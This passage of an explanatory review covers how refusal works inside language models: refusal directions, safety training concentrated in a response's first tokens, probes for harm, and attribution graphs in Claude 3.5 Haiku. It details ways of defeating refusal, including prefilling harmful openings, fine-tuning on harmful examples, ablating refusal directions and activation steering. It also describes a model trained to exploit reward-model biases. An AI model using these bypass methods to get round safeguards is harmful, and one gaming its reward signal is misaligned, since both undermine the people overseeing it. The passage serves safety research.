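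The researchers ran six searches over the MLP weights, adding blocks of four layers one at a time and always choosing the most helpful block next. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six. By itself, however, this block produced only 13 refusals out of 100. An even split of the 61 refusals across the seven blocks would have given each about nine, so the best block did better than average, but refusal is not confined to it.

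The blocks also interacted. Six of them together produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced the number to 61. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each block contains its own portion of refusal. Copying all the MLP weights also transferred some of the safety-trained model's mistakes. The resulting model wrongly refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, which were chosen in the same way as the harmful ones.

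Estimates of how much of a network refusal uses range from under 1% of the parameters, for the circuits in *SafeEvo*, to nearly half the blocks that feed the refusal direction. These figures don't really conflict, because they use different units, and some count only the parts used for refusal alone while others count everything that contributes to it.

### What later training leaves behind

Refusal does not persist well through fine-tuning. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it, so Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this by freezing the weights most important for safety during training. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, a Llama 2 model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests with no weights frozen and 89% with about two-thirds of them frozen. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, reducing the failure rate from 53% to 23%.

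They suspect that the new training creates paths around the original mechanism. If so, a mechanism can remain intact while the behavior disappears, so tests of persistence have to measure the model's behavior.

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on their internal representation of harmfulness. The fine-tuning seems to weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, as some adversarial prompts do.

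The two parts also appear at different times. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the open model OLMo-3 through training and found that directions related to moral content had nearly reached their final pretraining form after 1,000 steps, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. The finished model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart before fine-tuning, so it was mostly new. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory post, reports a compatible pattern. Directions from late pretraining have modest effects on the finished model, while those from later stages have much stronger effects.

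### Two readings of compactness

Many researchers treat the compactness of refusal as a sign of weakness. They see refusal as a patch that responds to a few familiar signs of harm. That would explain why refusal mostly emerges during fine-tuning, why it depends on so few dedicated weights, and why training on harmless data can undo it.

But a well-formed concept would also be compact. A network that assessed requests thoroughly would still need to combine its assessment into some simple signal for or against refusing. Ablating that signal would stop refusal whether the assessment behind it was careful or crude, so ablation can't be used to tell the two readings apart.

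Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment tested what goes into the signal. He used pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgments and copied activations from one to the other, first along a single direction related to moral content and then along more. Copying 16 directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on OLMo-3's moral judgments but only 24% of the full effect on refusal. A single direction for harm reproduced a similar share of the refusal effect, 33%. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on a narrow sense of harm and not on most of the moral information available, which favors the first reading. However, the experiment used only 42 pairs, and the uncertainty range for one direct comparison of the two effects includes zero.

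In Llama 3.1, by contrast, moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so refusal there seems more like a judgment based on broad evidence. Refusal was also less separable from moral judgment. Ablating the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions made almost no difference. In OLMo-3, accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. If refusal in Llama does depend on broad evidence, a lower separability score may accompany a richer mechanism.

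A decisive test would use pairs of requests that differ only in whether answering would cause harm, in forms that safety training didn't cover. Researchers would measure the harm signal, the refusal signal and the response. If refusal rests on a well-formed concept, the refusal signal should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, even those that sound alarming. If it rests on a patch, a probe for harm should still distinguish the two requests in each pair, but the refusal signal should not. If the probe fails too, the problem lies in recognizing harm, and the test provides little evidence about the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

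*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) came close to this test with matched requests in 18 languages. Refusal dropped sharply in languages with less training data, even though probes could often still detect the harm. This favors a patch, at least for the link between harm and refusal. Llama 3.1 was the most affected overall of the three models tested, and it was also the model whose refusal seemed to draw on the broadest moral content. A mechanism can evidently use rich information in English and still fail to respond to similar information in another language.

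## Why safety training mostly changes the start of a response

Refusal can fail in languages missing from safety training. It can also fail in the middle of a harmful answer, a point that a model almost never reaches if it refuses from the start.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow if it mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a response. After deep safety training, a model could start a harmful answer and still recover. They studied the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and their base models, which had only pretraining.

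### Changes concentrated in the first few tokens

The chat models almost always began their refusals with one or two stock phrases. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then prefilled the base models' responses, meaning they supplied the first words and let the models continue. Without a prefill, the base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 14.4% when its response began with "I apologize", and to 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the longer apology lowered the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had no safety training, so they must have learned from ordinary text that someone who starts to decline a request usually continues to decline it. Safety training could therefore make a model look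 safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model's predictions with its base model's, one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability:

KL = sum over all possible tokens of *p* · ln(*p* / *q*)

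Here *p* is the chat model's probability for a token and *q* is the base model's. Suppose the chat model opens with a refusal word 96% of the time and the base model does so 10% of the time. If we count all other words as a single outcome, the divergence is about 2.05. If the chat model has a 5% chance of switching to a refusal twenty tokens into a harmful answer, and the base model a 4% chance, the divergence there is about 0.001.

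On actual harmful answers, the predictions of the chat model and a model with no safety training diverged much more at the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the two models predict nearly the same continuation, even if the chat model still represents the harm internally.

The chat model's behavior was consistent with this. Llama 2 gave almost no harmful answers when it wrote the whole response itself. It gave them 42.1% of the time after the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time after they supplied 40. The model still retained some ability to avoid harm after 40 harmful tokens, since 43% of its responses weren't harmful.

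Further fine-tuning showed that safety depends heavily on the opening of a response. Six updates on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed its predictions most at the first few tokens. In another experiment, the researchers penalized moving away from the original probabilities, much more strongly for the first five tokens. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then raised the rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks about as well. Wei and colleagues had much less success when they froze safety-critical weights, probably because fine-tuning created paths around them, whereas a penalty on the model's output applies whichever path produces it.

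### Why training seldom reaches the middle of a harmful answer

Safety fine-tuning often starts with responses written by people. Nobody would naturally write a response that gives two steps of dangerous instructions and then refuses, so every refusal in these examples begins at the first word.

Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning on responses that the model writes itself. As the model improves, it starts fewer harmful answers, so it has fewer chances to learn to stop partway through one. Suppose it receives 100,000 harmful requests during training and starts a harmful answer to one in a thousand. If it stops partway through 1% of those 100 answers, it stops once and is rewarded for it. Once it starts a harmful answer to only one request in 100,000, it would need ten million requests to get a single such reward.

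A simple product shows the same effect:

chance of a harmful answer = chance of starting one × chance of continuing once started

Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of starting a harmful response and a 0.9 chance of continuing once it has started. Lowering the chance of starting by 0.01 reduces the product by 0.009, and lowering the chance of continuing by 0.01 reduces it by 0.008, so at first the two changes help about equally. But after training has cut the chance of starting to 0.01, lowering the chance of continuing by 0.01 reduces the product by only 0.0001. Training on average loss then does almost nothing to teach the model to stop a harmful response it has started.

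The two factors are interchangeable in this arithmetic, so it doesn't explain why the chance of starting falls first. That probably happens because the base model already continues a refusal once it has begun, so training only needs to change a few opening words. Learning to stop partway through an answer would mean changing the model's predictions at many different points in many different answers.

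Safety training itself makes it rare for the model to be partway through a harmful answer. Adding more harmful requests fixes a shortage of examples for plain refusals, but it doesn't make this situation more common if the model refuses every request at the first word. Developers have to start the model partway through harmful answers on purpose.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a general version of this argument for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the reward on people's judgments of responses. Let *h*ₜ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first *t* tokens. Young proves that the token at position *t* contributes

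average over prefixes of Cov(*h*ₜ, ∇ log *P*(token *t* | prefix))

to the gradient of expected harm. A prefix is everything the model has written before that token, and the term with ∇ is the change in the parameters that would make the token more likely. A covariance is zero if either quantity doesn't vary. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, that position therefore contributes nothing. Young calls the last position at which the choice still matters the harm horizon.

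The loss is averaged over prefixes that the model itself produces, so a harmful opening that appears in one response out of 10,000 gets one ten-thousandth of the weight it would have if every response began that way. Loss weight therefore applies to points within a response as well as to whole requests.

The harm horizon also depends on the model's current behavior. If a model never stops after starting a harmful answer, the opening determines how harmful the response will be, and the gradient doesn't push the model toward stopping, whereas it would if the model sometimes stopped. So the models that most need to learn to recover may be the least able to learn it from their own responses.

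Young proves that standard training does not directly shape a model's behavior after openings the model never produces. Young concludes that such training cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimize it, but the proof leaves open that the model may still behave well after those openings. The same parameters handle every position, so what a model learns about refusing at the first token could carry over to later ones. Young predicts that shared parameters will alter later predictions without making recovery more likely, but does not measure this. Llama 2's results suggest that any carryover was at best partial.

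### What a nearly certain token can teach

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for why safety training mostly changes the start of a response. They argue that once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict most of what follows, so training on the later tokens changes the model little.

Their theorem assumes that, after some position in the response, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. A language model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely affect it. If *C* is an upper limit on how sensitive the scores are to the parameters, then

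size of the gradient of the next-token probabilities < *C* · √(2ε)

If ε is 0.0002, the gradient is less than 2% of *C*. Lyu and colleagues show that a similar limit holds over many training steps if the learning rate is small enough, so the model's predictions later in the response stay close to the base model's. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

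To test the assumption, they measured these probabilities in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off near 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the theorem limits the gradient to *C*, but the conversion from scores to probabilities already keeps it at or below *C*/2, whatever the probabilities are. The theorem gives a tighter limit only when ε is below 1/8, meaning that the model must assign the next token a probability above 87.5%.

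An average near 0.5 could include many tokens that are almost certain, and the theorem would apply to those. Lyu and colleagues say their measurements support a softer version of the assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many continuations mean the same thing. This is reasonable, but the theorem supports only an idealized form of their explanation.

Later tokens can produce little overall change even when the base model isn't nearly certain of them, as long as its probabilities match how refusals usually continue. Suppose that half of the refusals in the training data continue with one word and half with another, and the base model already gives each a probability of 0.5. Each example pushes the model toward the word it contains, but over many examples the pushes cancel. The base model's probabilities surely don't match exactly, since developers choose refusals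 in a particular style, but they could be close enough that most of the learning happens on the opening words.

Both arguments are compatible with a model learning to recover after it starts a harmful answer. If a training example switched to a refusal halfway through such an answer, the base model would assign the switch a very low probability, so the gradient there would be large. The predictability of later tokens can explain why training on ordinary refusals leaves later positions mostly unchanged, but the model fails to learn recovery because its training data contains no examples of it.

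Safety training may change early tokens the most partly for reasons unrelated to safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens get stronger gradients in all language-model training because they influence every later prediction. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the differences between preferred and rejected responses in training data often lie in the early tokens. Refusal may be an extreme case of this general pattern, since its first words largely determine the rest.

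### Models that reason before answering

The original evidence came from two small chat models that are now several generations old. Opening words still strongly influence at least one newer base model, Olmo-3-7B. In examples from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), some opening tokens made it refuse a harmless question about stopping a computer program, though it answered all eight times without them. Other tokens suppressed its refusal of a harmful request.

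Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they could decide whether to refuse at any point along the way. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested four open models on 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, they sampled five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains. Both would vary equally if the model had decided before it started reasoning, so the reasoning influences the decision.

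The researchers then chose the prompts where reasoning mattered most and restarted two of the models from successive sentences of the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was determined more gradually. The difference may come from how the models learned to reason, but they also differ in size.

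Other results suggest that the decision usually comes earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe to predict refusal from four models' activations at the first token of their reasoning. The probe scored a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant response 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier that saw only the token, not the activations, did little better than chance. The outcome also seldom changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched from reasons to refuse to reasons to comply or the reverse, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the final answer.

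The difference in prompts helps reconcile the two studies. Ri and colleagues combined all their prompts, including many that get the same response from a model every time, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence results came from prompts on which the response varied. Whether a model complies or refuses may be settled before it writes anything in most cases, but during its reasoning in some of the uncertain ones. Ri and colleagues note that settling a clear case early isn't a fault. However, they also found that allowing a model to reason changed its usual decision on at most 30% of prompts. With reasoning, none of the four models became both less likely to comply with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

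Some models seem to lose their tendency to refuse when they start writing. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models built on the same or closely related base models. An internal refusal signal was fairly similar in both while they read a harmful request, but it dropped sharply in the reasoning models at the first token they wrote. Most of the reasoning models' responses began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refused. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related token reduced harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in another.

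*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a similar drop at the end of the reasoning in models that do poorly on safety tests. Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3 show little or no drop, so reasoning doesn't always cause one.

A written chain of thought can also help preserve a decision to refuse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Direction*, 2026) tried to reverse refusals in the Llama-based R1 model by changing its activations. This worked in 39% of cases when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the intervention. The original reasoning evidently helped maintain the refusal, and the new reasoning helped undo it.

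The clearest evidence that the training effect moves with the decision comes from models that stated the decision before replying. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two chat models assess the user's intent, state whether they would comply, and then reply. The KL divergence produced by reinforcement learning was spread across the assessment, peaked around the stated decision, and faded during the reply. Removing the decision from the format harmed safety more than any other change they tested. Young's theorem would predict roughly this pattern of divergence, because the choice of token affects expected harm most around the decision.

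The safety behavior of newer models is therefore not always in the first few tokens, but training still seems to mostly affect the part of a response that determines whether the model refuses. These experiments used open models of up to about 20 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may differ.

### Depth in tokens, layers and understanding

"Shallow" refers here to the position of tokens in a response, not to how much processing the model has done. A transformer runs all of its layers before it produces the first token, so a refusal that depends entirely on the opening word can still result from a long computation. The refusal direction in the previous section, for example, drew on a large share of the blocks before it.

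Depth in the response and depth in the network have to be measured separately. Yang and colleagues found that the refusal signal dropped at the first token, but they averaged the signal over all layers. That average can show where in the text the weakness occurs, but not whether it affects the whole network or only a few layers.

Another kind of depth, depth of understanding, is how much of what the model knows about a situation affects its decision. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that alignment would have this kind of depth if refusal drew on more of a model's moral knowledge instead of a narrow sense of harm. Such a model could still be unable to stop once it had begun a harmful answer, while a model that could recover from any harmful opening might react only to obvious signs of danger.

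*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether models respond safely when they have to work out that a request is harmful. When the text stated the harmful request outright, the models responded safely in 100% of cases on average. When they had to infer the purpose by combining separate pieces of information, the average fell to between 52% and 60%, depending on the kind of inference. These tests added no extra text, and the models still responded safely to 95% of explicit requests hidden in 64,000 tokens, so length wasn't the main problem. A comparison of token probabilities on openly harmful requests, like the one that revealed shallow alignment, would not detect this weakness.

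A model that reasons before answering can still base its refusals on a narrow sense of harm. Reblitz-Richardson describes one such model that changes its decision in response to arguments. Reasons that excused a harmful request could turn a near-certain refusal into compliance, and incriminating reasons could make the model refuse a harmless request. Yet its refusals depended on the same narrow sense of harm as those of OLMo-3, which doesn't revise its decisions in this way.

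## How refusal draws on concepts learned for other purposes

According to the borrowing view from the first section, safety training only has to connect concepts the network already has to a way of declining. This is the best argument against calling refusal a patch, which it resembles because safety training changes few of the network's parameters and mostly affects the start of a response.

### Tracing a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

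The most detailed evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a substitute model that replaces Haiku's neurons with 30 million features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features in the substitute influence each other and the next word. The substitute is imperfect, so they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing features in the real model.

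Haiku refused a prompt for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a combination that gives off a toxic gas, although it would advertise either product by itself. The prompt contains no violent or criminal language, so refusing it takes some knowledge of chemistry.

In the graph, features for the two products activated features for the dangers of mixing them. These activated features for harmful user requests, which activated features for an assistant that should refuse. The last features in the chain promoted the word "I", because Haiku usually began refusals with "I apologize".

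When the researchers suppressed the features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals, the refusal features weakened and Haiku wrote the advertisement, though it eventually added a warning. When they suppressed the harmful-request features instead, the knowledge of the danger remained, and Haiku wrote something more like a public safety announcement. The refusal therefore depended on knowledge that has many other uses, such as predicting the text on a bottle of bleach.

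In a third ablation, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features that mark a conversation between a user and an assistant. Haiku then immediately warned the user about the gas, a warning that its usual refusal had prevented. The researchers suspect that Haiku normally omits the warning because it was heavily trained to give a standard apology, even though a warning would arguably have been more useful.

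They also estimated how features influence each other across prompts in general. Among the features that influence a general harmful-request feature, they found ones for particular subjects such as assassination, blackmail and criminals. Features for particular harms respond mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, whereas harmful-request features respond to many kinds of harm, typically in conversations. When the researchers built their feature set from pretraining text alone, it contained very few refusal features. They propose that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then combines these into general harmful-request features that trigger refusal.

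If refusal draws on concepts learned for other purposes, a question about an obscure poison could activate a feature for poisoning that the network learned from detective novels. Safety training on better-known poisons could already have connected that feature to refusal.

The proposal is still a hypothesis, because the researchers examined a finished model and didn't observe how its mechanisms formed during training. Their graphs also gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. That selection could favor simple, orderly mechanisms. A refusal that relied on many unorganized word associations might well be among the cases they couldn't interpret.

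*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes similar wiring in a small open model, Gemma 2 2B. The researchers wrote three harmless requests that sounded slightly suspicious and calculated which early features would most strengthen the refusal direction. For a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, one was a feature for infectious disease. Activating it made the model refuse and mention a dangerous pathogen. For a question about getting a client to pay, activating a feature for scams made the model refuse to explain how to scam people. As a reader pointed out, the stated reasons are weak evidence because the refusal may be determined first and a justification generated afterward to fit it. The change from answering to refusing is better evidence that ordinary concepts contribute to refusal, though it comes from only three prompts.

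### Refusal before safety training

If models learn most of the components of refusal in pretraining, they should sometimes refuse without any safety training. *SafeEvo* found that they do. Some of these refusals may be imitation, since recent pretraining data contains a lot of text written by chatbots. That can't explain the behavior of Llama 2, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. In tests by Qi and colleagues, nearly a third of its base version's responses to harmful requests were not harmful, though some of those may have been nonsense instead of refusals. Ordinary writing contains plenty of examples of declining, because people often tell each other that they can't help or don't know how.

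In some models, fine-tuning may strengthen a refusal mechanism that already exists after pretraining, while in others it may build much of a new one. In the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating a refusal direction almost eliminates refusals, as it does in the chat versions. The same method fails in the older base model LLaMA 1 7B, which often declines by claiming that it doesn't understand or isn't able. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in the finished OLMo-3 model was mostly new.

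### How common examples can teach a rare case

*Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) explains mathematically how features learned from common categories can carry over to rare ones. In the paper's model, each word belongs to a hidden concept, and a sentence's category depends only on its sequence of concepts.

Suppose a network sees only one training sentence with the concept pattern dairy, dairy, vegetable, meat, vegetable ("cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek"). It must then classify "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce", which has the same pattern but a different word in every position. Comparing the two sentences word by word doesn't help, but the network can still get the answer right if it has learned from more common patterns that butter is interchangeable with cheese and carrots with lettuce.

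Laurent and colleagues prove two results about a simple classifier that gives each new sentence the category of the most similar training sentence. For any single task whose categories have different patterns, some set of features lets the classifier make no errors on rare patterns, even with one training example of each. But no set of features chosen in advance works well across tasks. With 150 words, five concepts, nine-word sentences and 1,000 categories, any fixed set fails on at least 98.4% of sentences with rare patterns, averaged over all possible tasks, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The features therefore have to be learned. A neural network with a suitable design learned them and made almost no errors.

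Each concept has 30 words, so a network with the right features needs only one training sentence to classify about 20 trillion sentences (30⁹) with the same pattern. But the training set contains at most 2,000 of the nearly two million possible patterns (5⁹), and the network can't determine the category of the others from these features.

The theory suggests that common concepts can let one example of refusal cover an enormous number of wordings, while a new kind of danger may need its own example. Real dangers are more alike than the patterns in this model, which the tasks assign to categories arbitrarily, so a network could learn a rule such as "decline to help someone hurt people" and apply it to kinds of harm that were absent from its training. The theory explains why shared features would help a network generalize in this way, but it does not show that a network trained on average loss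 will learn the rule.

### Caution as the resting state

Haiku also has a form of caution that works without any examples of the rare case. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport an invented person called Michael Batkin plays, its reply was an apology that it couldn't find a record of him. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that are on by default because they get input directly from features active in any conversation with a user. Features for familiar people and known answers switch them off, so Haiku answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan.

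For the invented name, the probability that Haiku would start to decline was 99.7%. Boosting the known-answer features lowered it to 9%, and "Chess" became the most likely answer. For Jordan, boosting the "can't answer" features raised the probability of declining to 54%. These interventions had to be very strong, and boosting the features for unknown names didn't make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

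With caution on by default, the network has to learn when to switch it off, and the names that call for this are the ones that appear most often in its training data. Obscure names leave the caution on, so the network doesn't have to learn anything about each of them.

Caution about harm seems to work differently, since features for danger had to switch the refusal on in the bleach example. Familiarity also doesn't reliably show that a request is safe. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the known-answer features even though Haiku couldn't answer correctly, and suppressing those features made it decline. If familiarity also switched off caution about harm, Haiku could answer a dangerous request made of familiar parts.

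### When the parts do not combine

A model can have every concept it needs to recognize a harmful request and still miss it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a request that concealed its dangerous subject, which Haiku had to work out. Haiku wrote the concealed word piece by piece without first representing its meaning. Once it had written the word, features for the dangerous subject and for a request for instructions were both active. But they didn't combine into the idea of a request for dangerous instructions, and the harmful-request features stayed mostly inactive.

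That changed only when Haiku stated in its reply what it was explaining. It gave some harmful information and then refused at the start of the next sentence. When the researchers activated a feature for the combined idea earlier, Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating features for the dangerous subject alone raised the chance of an immediate refusal to only 6%, even though they tried a range of strengths.

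Here, Haiku failed to combine the pieces. It had learned about the danger, and its harmful-request features worked once they became active, so this isn't clearly a case of a missing concept or a weak link to refusal. The same kind of failure may explain why, in the tests described in the previous section, models responded safely much less often when they had to infer a harmful purpose from scattered information. Reusing general concepts saves a network from learning each dangerous request separately, but only if it combines those concepts in time.

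### A general rule beside a hardwired habit

Training can also build both general structure and a narrow patch for the same behavior. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score responses during reinforcement learning. Those researchers first trained it on documents describing behaviors that reward models supposedly score highly, then trained it to perform some of those behaviors. It began to perform the others as well, such as often ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself.

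That spread to untrained behaviors suggests the model learned a general rule of pleasing reward models, and the researchers found features that seem to implement this rule. The main feature for the biases was active in all 100 short test conversations, but in only one of 100 when the same texts appeared outside a conversation. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of starting an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

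The model had practiced several behaviors, including adding chocolate to recipes. When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". This answer came mostly from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, which now promoted chocolate directly. The features for pleasing reward models contributed only weakly, but strongly suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables", so the answer still depended on them.

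Refusal could have a similar arrangement. Phrases that are common in safety training might trigger it directly, while unfamiliar requests depend on a weaker route through concepts of harm. A high refusal rate on familiar requests would then mostly measure the direct route. Even if the route through concepts of harm were also active on those requests, it might be too weak to produce a refusal on its own. This is only an analogy from one prompt and a specially trained model, but it is a good reason to test the routes separately.

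### Recognizing harm partway through an answer

Models that have begun a harmful answer usually continue it. They may no longer detect the harm, or they may detect it and continue anyway.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by prefilling models' responses with long stretches of harmful text. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue 0.4% of the time on one set of requests and at most 1.3% on three others. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

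The researchers then looked for signs that the models detected the harm. They took the short header of special tokens that marks the start of a chat model's reply, inserted it again partway through a response, and trained a probe on the activations at one of its tokens. In several families of models, these probes distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy on validation data. Inserting the header also affected behavior. When the researchers inserted it at regular intervals and let Gemma continue, the model refused in 79% to 94% of cases, depending on the set of requests, without further training.

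The results suggest that recognition of harm works at any depth in a reply, while the tendency to act on it is mostly confined to the start. However, the probes' accuracy may partly reflect how the researchers collected their data. The harmful responses came from a single GPT model that they had fine-tuned to misbehave, and the harmless ones came from two other collections, so a probe could do well by learning that model's writing style. The long prefills came from the same kind of source, so success on them doesn't rule this out.

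The tests with adversarial prompts are more convincing because Gemma wrote the harmful text itself. Using the probe to check each response every 25 tokens cut the success rate of these attacks from over 50% to 2%. The probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of responses to harmless requests that contained alarming words. Writing style can't easily explain both results.

It is harder to tell when the model recognizes the harm. A probe at the header reads what the model computes after receiving the header, which may differ from what it computed while writing. Probes on the last token of the response did worse, and harmful and harmless responses seemed to become harder to separate there as the response got longer. The header may therefore cause the model to assess text that it had only been continuing. It also returns the model to the start of a reply, where safety training taught it to refuse. The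 restored refusals are what one would expect if the model assesses harm well but this assessment triggers refusal only at the start of a reply.

*HARC* offers some evidence that models recognize harmfulness while writing a response. Its researchers averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of responses and found a harmfulness signal even for some requests that hadn't produced one when the model read them. The signal was only moderate for one heavily disguised type of request. Averaging may pick up a signal that is too faint to read from a single token, which could explain why Zhang and colleagues had less success with the last token. For some of the successful attacks, the refusal signal also returned strongly during the response, but the model still didn't refuse. The researchers conclude that the signal returned too late to change the model's course.

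### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can detect harmful requests even when the model has no concept of harm. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* tested probes at 39 points in a model's training, scoring each by the probability that it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored about 0.9 even near the start, when the model's weights were still nearly random. They were probably detecting words that occur mostly in harmful requests, since rewording the test requests lowered the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, the scores on reworded requests were high as well, so the finished model represented more than those words.

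In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test of how recognizing harm relates to refusing. They fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data, such as general instructions and math problems, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. They trained probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the new versions.

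Keeping the probes fixed matters because a newly trained probe can find information in a form that the rest of the network no longer uses. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) trained new probes on three coding models after harmful fine-tuning. The probes scored above 0.97 even though the models complied with most harmful requests. These scores show only that the information is still somewhere in the models.

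Cao and colleagues used the fixed probes to compare two positions. At the last token of the user's request, the probes scored at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, the probes still ranked requests well, but harmful and harmless requests had moved closer together. Versions that had lost much of their refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation there, compared with 87% in the other versions. Versions whose compliance had risen more tended to keep less separation.

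Telltale words could help explain the high scores at the end of the request, since fine-tuning doesn't change the wording, but they can't explain why the signal before the reply weakened as refusal declined. General disruption from fine-tuning doesn't fully explain it either. A probe for the length of the request also lost some separation at that position, but it lost less, and its losses didn't follow refusal as closely. Most plausibly, fine-tuning leaves recognition mostly intact and weakens its connection to refusal.

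Cao and colleagues note that their probes don't show what information a model uses. Showing that requires an intervention, such as suppressing the danger features in Haiku, which was tested on one prompt, or the broader experiments by Zhao and colleagues on the harmfulness direction. Both concern harm in the user's request. To study harm in the middle of a response, researchers could similarly ablate the harm signal at the reinserted header and check whether the model still refuses. If it did, the refusal wouldn't depend on the information the probe found.

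If concepts of harm survive later training better than their link to refusal, teaching something like that link earlier might help. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models that saw a special tag on harmful text throughout pretraining with models that saw it only in fine-tuning. After the models were trained further on harmless math problems, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on those that had seen the tag from the start, significantly less often than on the others. Some of refusal's fragility may therefore arise because developers usually teach it late, not because models rarely need it.

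## Rare high-stakes situations other than refusal

Developers train refusal more thoroughly than most other safety behaviors. Harmful requests are easy to write in large numbers, and most arrive in a single message with an obvious correct reply. Other dangerous situations develop gradually. An agent may be hundreds of steps into a legitimate task when continuing becomes dangerous, with no message to mark the change, and its training may contain few similar examples.

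In the studies of refusal, models often recognized harm in an unfamiliar request but failed to act on it. If the same is true elsewhere, an agent would be able to identify a dangerous situation when asked about it, but would otherwise carry on with its task. Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence on this.

### Security tests that reached the real internet

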